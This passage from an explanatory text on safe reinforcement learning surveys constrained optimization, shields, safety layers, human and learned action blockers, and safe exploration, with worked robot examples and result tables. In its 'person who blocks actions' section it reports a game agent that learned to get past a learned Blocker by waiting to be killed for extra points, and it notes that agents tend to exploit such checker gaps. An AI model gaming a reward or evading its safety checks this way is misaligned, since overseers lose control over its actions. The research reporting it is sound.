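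In a navigation task with the four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, Stooke and colleagues could also suppress the oscillation with a large K_I alone, but the Lagrange multiplier then jumped between extremes and the final reward fell. Adding a proportional term damped most of the oscillation and kept the reward high over a wide range of K_I. They measured the oscillation by summing the violations, without letting costs below the limit offset those above it. In another experiment, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

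The constants also depend on the units of reward. If the delivery robot's rewards were ten times larger, the right λ would be 210.5, and a controller tuned for 21.05 would react too slowly. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost part of the policy update so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. With this rescaling, they got nearly identical training curves on PointGoal1 when multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

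### What later tests of the multiplier found

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much PID control helps across tasks. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, with a cost limit of 25. They measured the share of training steps over the limit after the cost first came within it. On a task where the robot circles inside a boundary, PID control reduced this share from 44.7% to 17.3%. On a button-pressing task, the share rose from 24.4% to 26.6%. On a goal-reaching task, the cost never came within the limit with PID control.

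This is limited evidence against PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the constants, with no derivative term, but it does show that the method needs tuning for each task. They also trained policies with many fixed multipliers to find the best one for each task. The automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on two others, apparently because changing the multiplier during training changes how the policy learns. Training with λ fixed at the final value from a successful run might therefore produce a worse policy.

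Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use a controller called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which changes the PID method in two ways. First, its target starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly to the limit, so it allows some violations early in training by design. Second, it continually estimates the effect of everything else that raises or lowers the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts the multiplier to compensate.

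The table gives the percentage of violations during training on two simulated tasks, pushing a box with a car and driving a race car to a goal. Zhang and colleagues added each kind of multiplier to four standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, TRPO, DDPG and TD3.

| Algorithm and task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, racing | 81% | 72% | 47% |
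| TRPO, pushing | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, racing | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, racing | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, racing | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, but with DDPG and TD3 on the racing task, the improvement was only a few percentage points. The lowest rate in the table is still 29%. The method's developers ran the comparison, and their baseline results vary between experiments. With TRPO on the racing task, the ordinary multiplier's violation rate is 64% in the main comparison and 87% in a test of parameter settings. ADRC is also sensitive to tuning. Changing one of its constants from 0.01 to 1 raised PPO's violation rate on the racing task from 20% to 70%.

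On a simulated swimming task with PPO, the final policies trained with PID had an average cost of 22.4 and a violation rate of 28%, compared with 16.8 and 14% for those trained with ADRC. A controller can therefore reduce violations partly by keeping the average cost lower, which leaves more room for the cost to fluctuate without exceeding the limit.

Another approach, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. This penalty grows as soon as the violation does, so it damps the oscillation much as the proportional term does. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), the augmented Lagrangian produced steadier multipliers and reached the safety threshold sooner than the ordinary Lagrangian. It also added no measurable training time when combined with a standard algorithm.

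The problem becomes harder when the constraint applies to each state separately and a neural network assigns each state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such networks oscillate more than a single multiplier does, partly because a network generalizes between similar states, so a large multiplier at a hazard can spread to safe states nearby. The paper proposes an augmented Lagrangian for these networks too and proves that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions. The policy can still violate the constraint before they converge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that any multiplier permits violations if it reacts too slowly and makes the policy overly cautious if it reacts too aggressively.

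### Constraining each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every new policy within the limit. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward or cost the action is expected to bring than the policy's average in the same state. Given the current policy π_k, CPO looks for a new policy π that solves

maximize E[A_R(s, a)]
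subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and average KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

A_R and A_C are the advantages for reward and cost. The first constraint limits the new policy's predicted cost. The second defines a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may change in one update. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

Suppose the delivery robot starts by splitting its trips evenly between the routes. With δ = 0.01, it can shift its share of short trips by about 7 percentage points per update. When no allowed update can meet the limit, CPO takes a step that only reduces the cost. The first five policies exceed the limit, and the sixth can bring the share of short trips down to 21%. With exact estimates, the robot stays there, because any increase in short trips would break the cost constraint. It doesn't keep swinging like the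 Lagrangian robot, because CPO has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next.

The trust region matters because the advantages come from states that the old policy visited. A new policy may reach other states, and the prediction becomes less reliable as the policies grow apart. If the exact update problem has a solution, CPO's theory bounds the new policy's cost:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

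Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. But if no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound allows any policy at these settings. The bound is useful in practice for showing that smaller updates make large violations less likely.

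Even this bound assumes that the algorithm knows the advantages and solves the problem exactly. With neural networks, CPO estimates the advantages from samples and replaces the constraints with simple approximations. It then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold, but a policy that satisfies them can still exceed the actual cost limit. This may help explain why CPO repeatedly exceeded the limit early in training in the MASE experiments. Stooke and colleagues note that simpler Lagrangian algorithms did at least as well as CPO in Ray and colleagues' comparison.

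Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO), published by Yang, Rosca and colleagues in 2020, updates the policy in two steps. It first improves the reward within a trust region, ignoring cost, and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies an approximation of the cost constraint. A robot at 21% would move to about 27% in the first step and return to 21% in the second, without running the intermediate policy. SPACE, a later method, adds demonstrations to this projection.

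The projection also works when the starting policy is unsafe, since it moves the policy toward the safe set. But a very unsafe policy can require a long step, and the approximation of the cost is less accurate over longer steps. PCPO's bound on violations is therefore looser when the current policy is over the limit. Like CPO, PCPO depends on sampled estimates of the cost.

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, takes a step to increase reward if the estimated cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce cost. It needs neither a multiplier nor a projection. Suppose the delivery robot starts at an even split, changes its share by 2 percentage points per step and has no tolerance. Its first 15 policies exceed the limit. After that, it alternates between 20% and 22%, so every second policy still exceeds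 the limit, but only by about 0.002 collisions per trip.

CRPO's guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the iterations in which the estimated cost was acceptable. It does not cover the policies that triggered a cost-reducing step, although the agent had to run them to find out they were unsafe. An estimation error can trigger the wrong kind of step near the limit. When neural networks estimate the costs, the guarantee includes an approximation error that more training alone does not remove.

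### Keeping the policy away from the limit

Barrier methods penalize a policy before it reaches the limit. A common form is

maximize J_R(π) + (1/τ) log(d − J_C(π))

The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the cost approaches *d*, and τ controls how close the policy can get. With τ = 10, the delivery robot takes the short route on 18.6% of trips. Its expected cost is 0.045 and its reward is 6.74, which is 0.1 below the best possible. In general, the robot's reward per trip is 1/τ below the best possible, and its expected cost is 0.0475/τ below the limit.

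A larger τ recovers more reward but leaves a smaller margin below the cost limit. At τ = 100, the loss is only 0.01, but the margin is less than 0.0005 collisions per trip. The robot would need about 200,000 trips to estimate its collision rate with a standard error that small. With fewer trips, it could exceed the limit without detecting it.

This barrier also requires the initial policy to be under the cost limit. A robot that begins by always taking the short route has d − J_C = −0.15, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Stooke and colleagues raise this objection to interior-point policy optimization (IPO), a barrier method from 2020, because a randomly initialized agent may begin over the limit and noisy estimates can make a safe policy appear unsafe.

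Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace the logarithm with a straight line near the limit and beyond it. Their method is also abbreviated PCPO but is unrelated to the projection method. The penalty is now defined for every policy, and its slope never exceeds τ. Past the limit, each extra unit of cost adds τ to the penalty. For the delivery robot, τ has to exceed 21.05. With τ = 10, the penalty alone would not stop the robot from always taking the short route, so the designer again needs to know roughly how large τ must be. The full method also adds an exploration bonus near the limit.

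Yang and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated robots with speed limits. They set each cost limit to half the cost of an agent trained without constraints. The table shows average costs over six runs.

| Robot | Cost limit | IPO | TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | Preemptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 247 | 259 | 239 |
| Walker | 333 | 344 | 295 | 313 |
| Ant | 465 | 505 | 467 | 449 |
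| HalfCheetah | 450 | 476 | 515 | 432 |

IPO exceeded the limit on three of the four robots, even though its barrier is supposed to prevent this. The preemptive penalty stayed within all four limits on average, and on two circling tasks the cost reportedly stayed below the limit throughout training. Speed limits are probably a favorable test for barriers, because an untrained robot starts out safe by barely moving. A robot that starts among obstacles or people may not have a safe policy to begin with.

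## Checking each action before it is taken

The optimization methods above correct a policy after it has run, so an agent that starts with an unsafe policy causes some harm before they take effect. A checker placed between the policy and the environment can act sooner. At every step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The checker judges whether the action could lead to a violation.
3. If the action passes, the agent takes it. If not, the checker substitutes another action.
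4. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the result, sometimes with a penalty for the rejected action.

MASE, with its emergency stop, follows this pattern. In principle the loop can keep even an untrained policy safe, because safety depends on the checker and the substitute. But the checker has to detect danger while a safe substitute still exists. Suppose the delivery robot is driving toward a wall at 2 meters per second and can brake at 1 meter per second squared, so it needs 2 meters to stop. When the wall is 2.2 meters away, a checker that predicts only half a second ahead approves full speed, because the robot will still be 1.2 meters from the wall. At that distance, no action can prevent the collision.

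### Shields computed from a rule and a model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) avoid this problem by planning ahead. Before learning starts, they compute a shield from a temporal-logic safety rule and an abstraction, a simplified model that lists what the environment might do next, without probabilities.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Water flows in at 1 to 2 liters per second while a valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 liter per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn which water levels save energy while following these rules.

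The algorithm treats this as a game against an environment that makes the worst move the abstraction allows. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment can force a move into a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits an action only if it leads to an unmarked state whatever the environment does. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 liters, so opening it at 94 liters could fill the tank to 100.

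A shield can either give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from or replace the policy's choice if it is unsafe. Replacement also works for a policy that was trained without a shield. In both cases, the shield blocks only actions that, according to the abstraction, could break the rule.

In a simulation where a car had to circle a block, an agent with a shield never hit a wall and learned faster than an agent without one, which still hit walls at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing how well the agent learned. A shield can be much simpler than the environment it works in. The Seaquest agent learned from the screen images, but its shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board.

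The guarantee fails if the environment does something the abstraction leaves out. If a pressure surge raised the inflow to 2.5 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters could add 7.5 liters and overflow the tank. The algorithm offers no protection against this, because it counts any behavior outside the abstraction as a win for the shield. Some later shields adapt when the dynamics change. A designer can also include surges in the abstraction from the start, but the shield then blocks more actions. If the abstraction allowed any pedestrian to step in front of the delivery robot at any moment, the shield might not let the robot drive on a busy sidewalk.

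### Correcting an action as little as possible

A checker cannot list every permitted action when the actions are continuous quantities such as speed. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer to the policy, which finds the safe action closest to the proposed one. The layer monitors a safety signal, a measured quantity such as a temperature that must stay at or below a limit C. A small neural network predicts how the signal responds to an action *a*:

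next signal ≈ c̄(s) + g(s)·a

Here c̄(s) is the current signal, and g(s) holds one sensitivity for each component of the action. If μ(s) is the proposed action, the safety layer solves

minimize ½‖a − μ(s)‖² subject to c̄(s) + g(s)·a ≤ C

When at most one constraint is active at a time, the solution takes two lines of arithmetic:

λ = max(0, (c̄(s) + g(s)·μ(s) − C) / (g(s)·g(s)))

a* = μ(s) − λ g(s)

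The Lagrange multiplier λ is computed afresh for each action, so it does not accumulate errors like the multiplier in the previous section.

Suppose the delivery robot drives along a building, and the road begins 2 meters from the wall. The operator sets C at 1.8 meters to leave a margin. The robot is 1.6 meters from the wall, and the policy proposes a forward speed of 1 and a sideways speed of 0.6, in meters per second. The sensitivities are 0.1 and 0.5, so the predicted distance is 1.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.0 meters, which is 0.2 over the limit. The multiplier is 0.2 / (0.01 + 0.25) ≈ 0.77, and the corrected speeds are 0.92 forward and 0.22 sideways, which bring the predicted distance down to 1.8 meters. If the pavement slopes and the true sideways sensitivity is 0.8, the robot ends up at 1.86 meters. This is over the operator's limit, but the margin keeps the robot off the road.

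Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. Over ten training runs per task, they counted no violations with the layer. When they instead penalized the agent for coming near a boundary, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation at every width of the penalty zone. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

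The count of zero excludes the preparation, when the prediction network trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. An episode ended whenever the agent broke a limit. Dalal and colleagues argue that in a real plant, a conservative backup controller would take over at that point. The method therefore needs suitable logs, or a second safeguard while someone collects them. Repeating one random action throughout each episode, instead of choosing a new one at every step, made the predictions more accurate but, unexpectedly, made the safety layer worse. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a checker will work.

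The layer looks only one step ahead, and Dalal and colleagues limit their claims to systems where a correction in one or a few steps is enough. A control barrier function, a tool from control theory, builds the longer view into the constraint itself. It is a function h(s) that is zero or positive in every state from which the agent can stay safe. The checker allows h to shrink only in proportion to its current value:

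dh/dt ≥ −α h(s)

The permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as *h* approaches zero, so *h* cannot become negative. This condition restricts each action directly, whereas the barrier penalties in the previous section change the training objective.

For the robot approaching a wall, a suitable *h* is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With a distance *x*, a speed *v*, an acceleration *u* and a braking limit *b*, the condition becomes

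h = x − v²/(2b) and u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With *b* = 1 and α = 1, the robot moving at 2 meters per second may keep its speed when the wall is 4 meters away. When the wall is 2.2 meters away, where the short-sighted checker approved full speed, the robot has to brake at 0.9 or more. At a distance of 2 meters, it has to brake at the full rate of 1. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever *h* is not negative, so a safe substitute always exists in this model. The designer has to find such an *h* and know the dynamics well enough to calculate how it changes. If the pavement is wet and the brakes manage only 0.8, the robot needs 2.5 meters to stop. If it keeps its speed until it is 2 meters from the wall, it hits the wall at about 0.9 meters per second.

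### Estimating danger from experience

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic Q_C(s, a) to estimate the probability of failure after taking action *a* in state *s*. The only safety information used in training is whether the agent has failed, for example by falling over. The method uses neither a model nor a measured safety signal.

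Such an estimate is least reliable for actions the agent has rarely tried. If it is too low, the agent takes a dangerous action, so the method deliberately makes the critic overestimate danger. Each update minimizes

α (E_data[Q_C] − E_policy[Q_C]) + ½ E_data[(Q_C − target)²]

The target combines the observed outcome with the critic's own estimate for the next state, and the squared term fits the critic to it. The other term lowers the estimates for actions in the recorded data and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose. If the critic could set each estimate independently, the minimum would be

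Q_C(s, a) = target + α (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

where β(a|s) is the share of recorded actions in state *s* that were *a*. Suppose the delivery robot can cross a driveway or wait, the target is 0.10 for both, and α is 0.05. The robot crossed in 10% of the recorded cases, but its new policy crosses 40% of the time. The estimate for crossing rises to 0.10 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.25, and the estimate for waiting falls to about 0.083. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the estimate is 0.15. This average can never be below the target, but the estimate for an individual action can.

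Before acting, the agent samples actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimate is at or below a threshold:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failures per episode)

Here χ is the permitted probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is only 0.0002. If the recent failure rate exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, so no action can pass. The agent then takes whichever of 100 sampled actions has the lowest estimated probability of failure, which may still be dangerous. Recovery RL instead switches to a separate recovery policy, and SOOPER falls back on a policy known to be safe.

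In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Quite a few failures remained even with χ = 0, because the critic is inaccurate early in training. The failure rate dropped below the threshold after about 500 episodes. Where offline data is available, it can be used to train the critic beforehand. The method's theoretical bound on failures contains the same term that made CPO's bound too loose to be useful.

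A fixed threshold works badly when every available action is risky. SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), compares the proposed action with that of a backup policy and intervenes if the proposed action adds too much risk. If the allowed increase is 5 percentage points, then on a crowded street where the backup's action has a 10% risk of collision, SAILR allows an action with a 12% risk. On an empty street where the backup's risk is 1%, it blocks an action with an 8% risk. A fixed threshold of 10% would block the first action and allow the second.

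### A person who blocks actions

People can recognize some dangers that nobody has written down as a rule or a penalty. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours. The person blocked catastrophic actions, and the agent received a penalty for each one. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the rest of training.

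Each game had one kind of catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

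An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed badly. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not prevent this, probably because the position looked different from its training examples. Correcting labeling mistakes for 20 minutes and retraining the Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. Reinforcement learning agents tend to find such gaps whenever an unsafe action earns more reward, so a checker that is accurate on recorded data may become less accurate as the agent learns.

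Substitute actions were easy to find in these games. In Pong, the Blocker replaced each blocked action with moving the paddle up, which works because the danger is at the bottom. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. They note that losing a point in Pong often results from an error hundreds of frames earlier, which a person who steps in at the end can't undo.

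They also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person needed about 4.4 hours to collect 120 examples of attempted catastrophes (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). These attempts were frequent at first, but once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one per 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. Training the Blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is cautious.

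### Learning to manage without help

A policy that is safe behind a checker may be unsafe without it. Saunders and colleagues had a person block catastrophes early in some agents' training, then removed the person and only penalized each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could earn in an episode. Agents trained this way caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but the rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the games.

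To find out why, they measured how often an agent in Pong still attempted catastrophes while the Blocker was on. The table shows attempts per episode.

| Policy | Learning continues | Learning stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions with some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued, which suggests catastrophic forgetting. An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting examples of it, and later updates can erase what the network learned about it. Even after the agent mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Freezing the policy might make the Blocker unnecessary in a game this simple, but an agent that keeps learning still needs it.

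An agent can also come to depend on a shield because of the way the algorithm assigns rewards. If the agent proposes an unsafe action and the shield substitutes a safe one, the algorithm can credit the resulting reward to the unsafe proposal, so nothing discourages the agent from proposing it again. A penalty discourages such proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that unsafe actions may still be part of the final policy. They conclude that a shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training, with or without the penalty. Dalal and colleagues saw corrections become less frequent as the spaceship learned, but they did not report how the policy behaved without the safety layer.

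SAILR trains the agent to avoid interventions. It sets up a second decision problem in which an intervention ends the episode with a penalty, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it. If the intervention rule meets certain conditions and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy, the final policy has a safety guarantee even when it runs without the rule. With neural networks, it is hard to confirm that a policy is nearly optimal.

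*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) uses an automatic instructor that moves the learner to a safe state whenever it enters a trigger state. The instructor does not need to be able to perform the task. Training is safe if the trigger states include every unsafe state and the learner cannot reach an unsafe state directly from a non-trigger state. If the delivery robot can skid from a non-trigger state into the road in a single step, the instructor cannot reset it in time.

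The learner also has a limit on how often the instructor may reset it. If the operator accepts an expected 0.05 failures per trip, the instructor could allow 0.03 resets and 0.02 failures. The two limits must add up to no more than 0.05 because, once the instructor is gone, a trip that would have needed a reset might end in failure. A learner that meets both limits is safe enough on its own. It may exceed the reset limit while still learning, since the instructor keeps it safe.

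The instructor also learns which kind of help to use at each stage by teaching a series of learners and comparing their final results. In two simulated environments, learners taught this way earned at least as much reward as learners without a curriculum. Turchetta and colleagues report that the learners taught this way also stayed safe throughout training. Where the resets could not guarantee complete safety, the method still improved safety during training by three orders of magnitude over existing approaches.

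*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving policy trained in a simpler simulated environment as a teacher to help a student learn to change lanes on a highway. Each step has a cost, which rises as the gap to a nearby vehicle falls below the distance driven in 1.2 seconds. At 20 meters per second, the required gap is 24 meters, so a gap of 12 meters gives a cost of 0.5. When the cost of a step exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. It takes over only after that step, so it can't prevent the first step that exceeds the threshold.

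The threshold changes with the share of steps on which the teacher has recently been driving:

τ ← τ + 0.5 (target share − recent share), kept between 0 and a maximum

If the target is 5% and the teacher's recent share is 1%, the threshold τ rises by 0.02, so the teacher steps in less readily. The rule is based on the assumption that less help means a safer student, but raising τ itself reduces the teacher's share. Once the share is below the target, the teacher can therefore keep stepping in less often even if the student has stopped improving. The method also adjusts how strongly the teacher's preferences and recorded actions influence the student's learning.

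The table shows results from tests in medium traffic, all run after training except the untrained student's. SAC with a Lagrange multiplier is a constrained learning method without a teacher.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1% |
| Untrained student | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75% |
| Student trained with the full method | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% |
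| Student trained with fixed teacher intervention only | 37.30 | 0.75 | 39% |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 43.57 | 1.69 | 8% |

The fully trained student crashed as rarely as its teacher and drove faster. With fixed intervention only, the student crashed almost five times as often as the agent trained without a teacher, possibly because the teacher had handled the dangerous situations for the student. In tests with recorded traffic from a real highway, the fully trained student crashed in 9% of episodes, compared with 10% for a policy that started from the teacher's network but had no intervention during training.

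## Exploring outward from a policy known to be safe

A checker can protect a learning agent only if it has a safe action to fall back on and a reliable way to judge the alternatives. One family of methods gets both by starting from a policy that is already safe. The agent learns a model of its environment and tracks the model's uncertainty. It tries a new behavior only if that behavior would be safe under every model that fits the data so far. As data accumulate, fewer models fit, so more behaviors qualify.

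As it explores, the delivery robot should enter a new place only if it can get back from there to places it knows. This requirement, called returnability, goes back to work by Moldovan and Abbeel in 2012 on problems with finitely many states. Suppose the robot finds a ramp that leads down to an empty courtyard. There is nothing to hit there, but the ramp is too steep to climb, so a robot that checks only for collisions drives in and gets stuck. In a problem like Heaven or Hell, returnability rules out both actions because neither has a way back, so the agent avoids Hell but also never finds Heaven.

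### Growing a safe set

To explore step by step from a safe policy, the agent has to predict the risk of options it has not tried. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for each untried option. The margin is narrow near existing data and widens farther away.

A simpler rule shows how a safe set grows. Suppose the operator knows that leaving at 9:00 causes 0.01 collisions per trip and that this rate changes by at most 0.02 per hour. With a limit of 0.05, every departure between 7:00 and 11:00 is safe, because 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.05. The robot then makes some trips at 11:00 and estimates a rate of 0.03 ± 0.01. The rate at 11:00 is at most 0.04, so the robot can leave as late as 11:30. More trips at 11:00 would shrink the margin of error and move the latest safe departure toward noon.

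A robot that only pursued reward might never get this far. If leaving at 9:00 gave the highest reward in the safe set, the robot would keep leaving then and learn nothing about noon, which might give a higher reward. Safe exploration therefore has to gather data near the boundary of the safe set even when the reward there is low. The expansion can also get stuck. If the sidewalk is too crowded at noon but empty at 15:00, the robot cannot reach the afternoon in small safe steps, even though afternoon trips may be the safest of all.

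SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015) applies safe-set expansion to systems with a few adjustable settings. In 2016, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause used Gaussian processes for safe exploration in MDPs with finitely many states. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods of this family have worked safely on real systems with little data, but that keeping an explicit safe set limits them to simple controllers. The algorithm can track the values of a single setting, such as a departure time, but not every combination of the thousands of weights that a neural network policy can have.

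ActSafe, the method they propose, defines the safe set through a model of the dynamics:

next state = f(s, a) + noise

The agent learns a prediction μ(s, a) of the unknown function f, along with an uncertainty σ(s, a). A function counts as plausible if it stays within βσ of μ for every state and action, where β sets the width of the range. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its expected cost under the worst plausible function:

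P(π) = max over plausible f of J_C(π, f)

A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

D is an upper bound on the difference between the two policies' costs, and it grows as their actions differ more. In the departure example, P is 0.04 at 11:00 and D is 0.01 for half an hour, so 11:30 just qualifies.

ActSafe trains in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores reward and runs the safe policy that leads to the most uncertain situations. It then maximizes reward within the enlarged set of safe policies. As et al. prove that, with high probability, the policy in every episode respects the cost limit and the final policy is close to the best one the expansion can reach. The proof assumes at least one safe policy to start from and dynamics that a Gaussian process can represent. The required number of episodes grows at least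 with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by 64 or more.

In tests with Gaussian processes on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the prediction μ but ignored its uncertainty was unsafe. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than the unsafe versions.

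For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks that each learn to predict the next state, and used the disagreement between the networks as the measure of uncertainty. Newly initialized networks contain no information about safety, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behavior. After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the three methods they compared it with. The warm-up makes sense if someone can supervise the agent or run it in a controlled setting, but any accidents during the warm-up still count as training accidents.

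### Handing control to a prior policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) introduces SOOPER, which starts with a prior policy, obtained from a simulator or offline data, that is safe but may perform poorly. A second policy, the learner, chooses the actions, and the prior policy takes over when the learner comes too close to the cost limit. SOOPER needs neither an explicit safe set nor a separate exploration stage.

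SOOPER models the dynamics with an ensemble. Before each action, it estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. It also adds a surcharge for uncertainty to every step of this imagined continuation:

Q(s, a) = expected sum of γᵗ [ c(s_t, a_t) + λ ‖σ(s_t, a_t)‖ ]

The sum starts with the proposed action, and the prior policy chooses every later action. ‖σ‖ is the overall size of the ensemble's disagreement, and λ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. The disagreement penalty replaces a search for the worst plausible model, which would take too much computation. If λ is large enough, the estimate is at least as high as the cost under that model.

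The learner may act at step *t* only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

Otherwise the prior policy takes over and keeps control until the end of the episode.

Suppose the delivery robot has brushed against a hedge, to which the operator assigns a cost of 0.02, and the limit for the trip is 0.05. The learner proposes a shortcut through an alley. Without discounting, the predicted cost of entering the alley and then following the prior policy is 0.01, and the uncertainty penalty is 0.03 because the robot has little data about alleys. The total is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.06, which exceeds the limit, so the prior policy takes over. After more trips nearby, the penalty drops to 0.01. The total for the same situation is now 0.04, so the robot may enter the alley.

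The prediction was 0.01 on both trips, so the action became acceptable only because of better knowledge. This is why SOOPER has to collect data about situations it is unsure of. SOOPER also lets the learner take routes that the prior policy never takes, as long as the prior policy could still finish the trip safely from there.

### Learning to avoid handovers

Between episodes, SOOPER trains the learner in simulated trips generated by the ensemble. Unsafe actions cause no harm there, but a simulated trip ends as soon as an action would trigger a handover. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point.

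Suppose one plan earns 3 before a handover, and the prior policy would earn at least 2 more. SOOPER scores the plan at 5, so the learner prefers another plan that earns 6 without a handover. If no such plan exists, triggering the handover may be the best choice. Because SOOPER includes the possible handover in the simulated problem, the learner needs no separate constraint, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. SAILR also ends an episode when its backup policy intervenes, but its designer has to choose the penalty.

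SOOPER also adds a bonus to the training reward for visiting states and actions where the ensemble's predictions disagree. The same uncertainty raises the estimated cost in the safety check, which limits how far the learner can go as the bonus draws it toward unfamiliar situations. The learner leaves the safe region unexplored if the bonus is too small and wastes episodes on places that don't matter if it is too large. Wendl and colleagues found that an intermediate bonus worked best in the cart-and-pole task.

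To test the effect of ending simulated trips at a handover, they also trained a version that let the trips continue. On the cart-and-pole task and a simulated race car, costs fell during training with the normal version but stayed high with the altered one, because its learner could not find out that its actions would trigger a handover. With the normal version, the prior policy took over less and less often as training went on.

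### What the two theorems promise

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every training episode. It rests on these assumptions:

- The noise in the dynamics is Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, at no more than a known rate.
- The dynamics belong to a class of functions whose complexity has a known bound, so that data from one situation carry over to similar ones.
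- The prior policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start.
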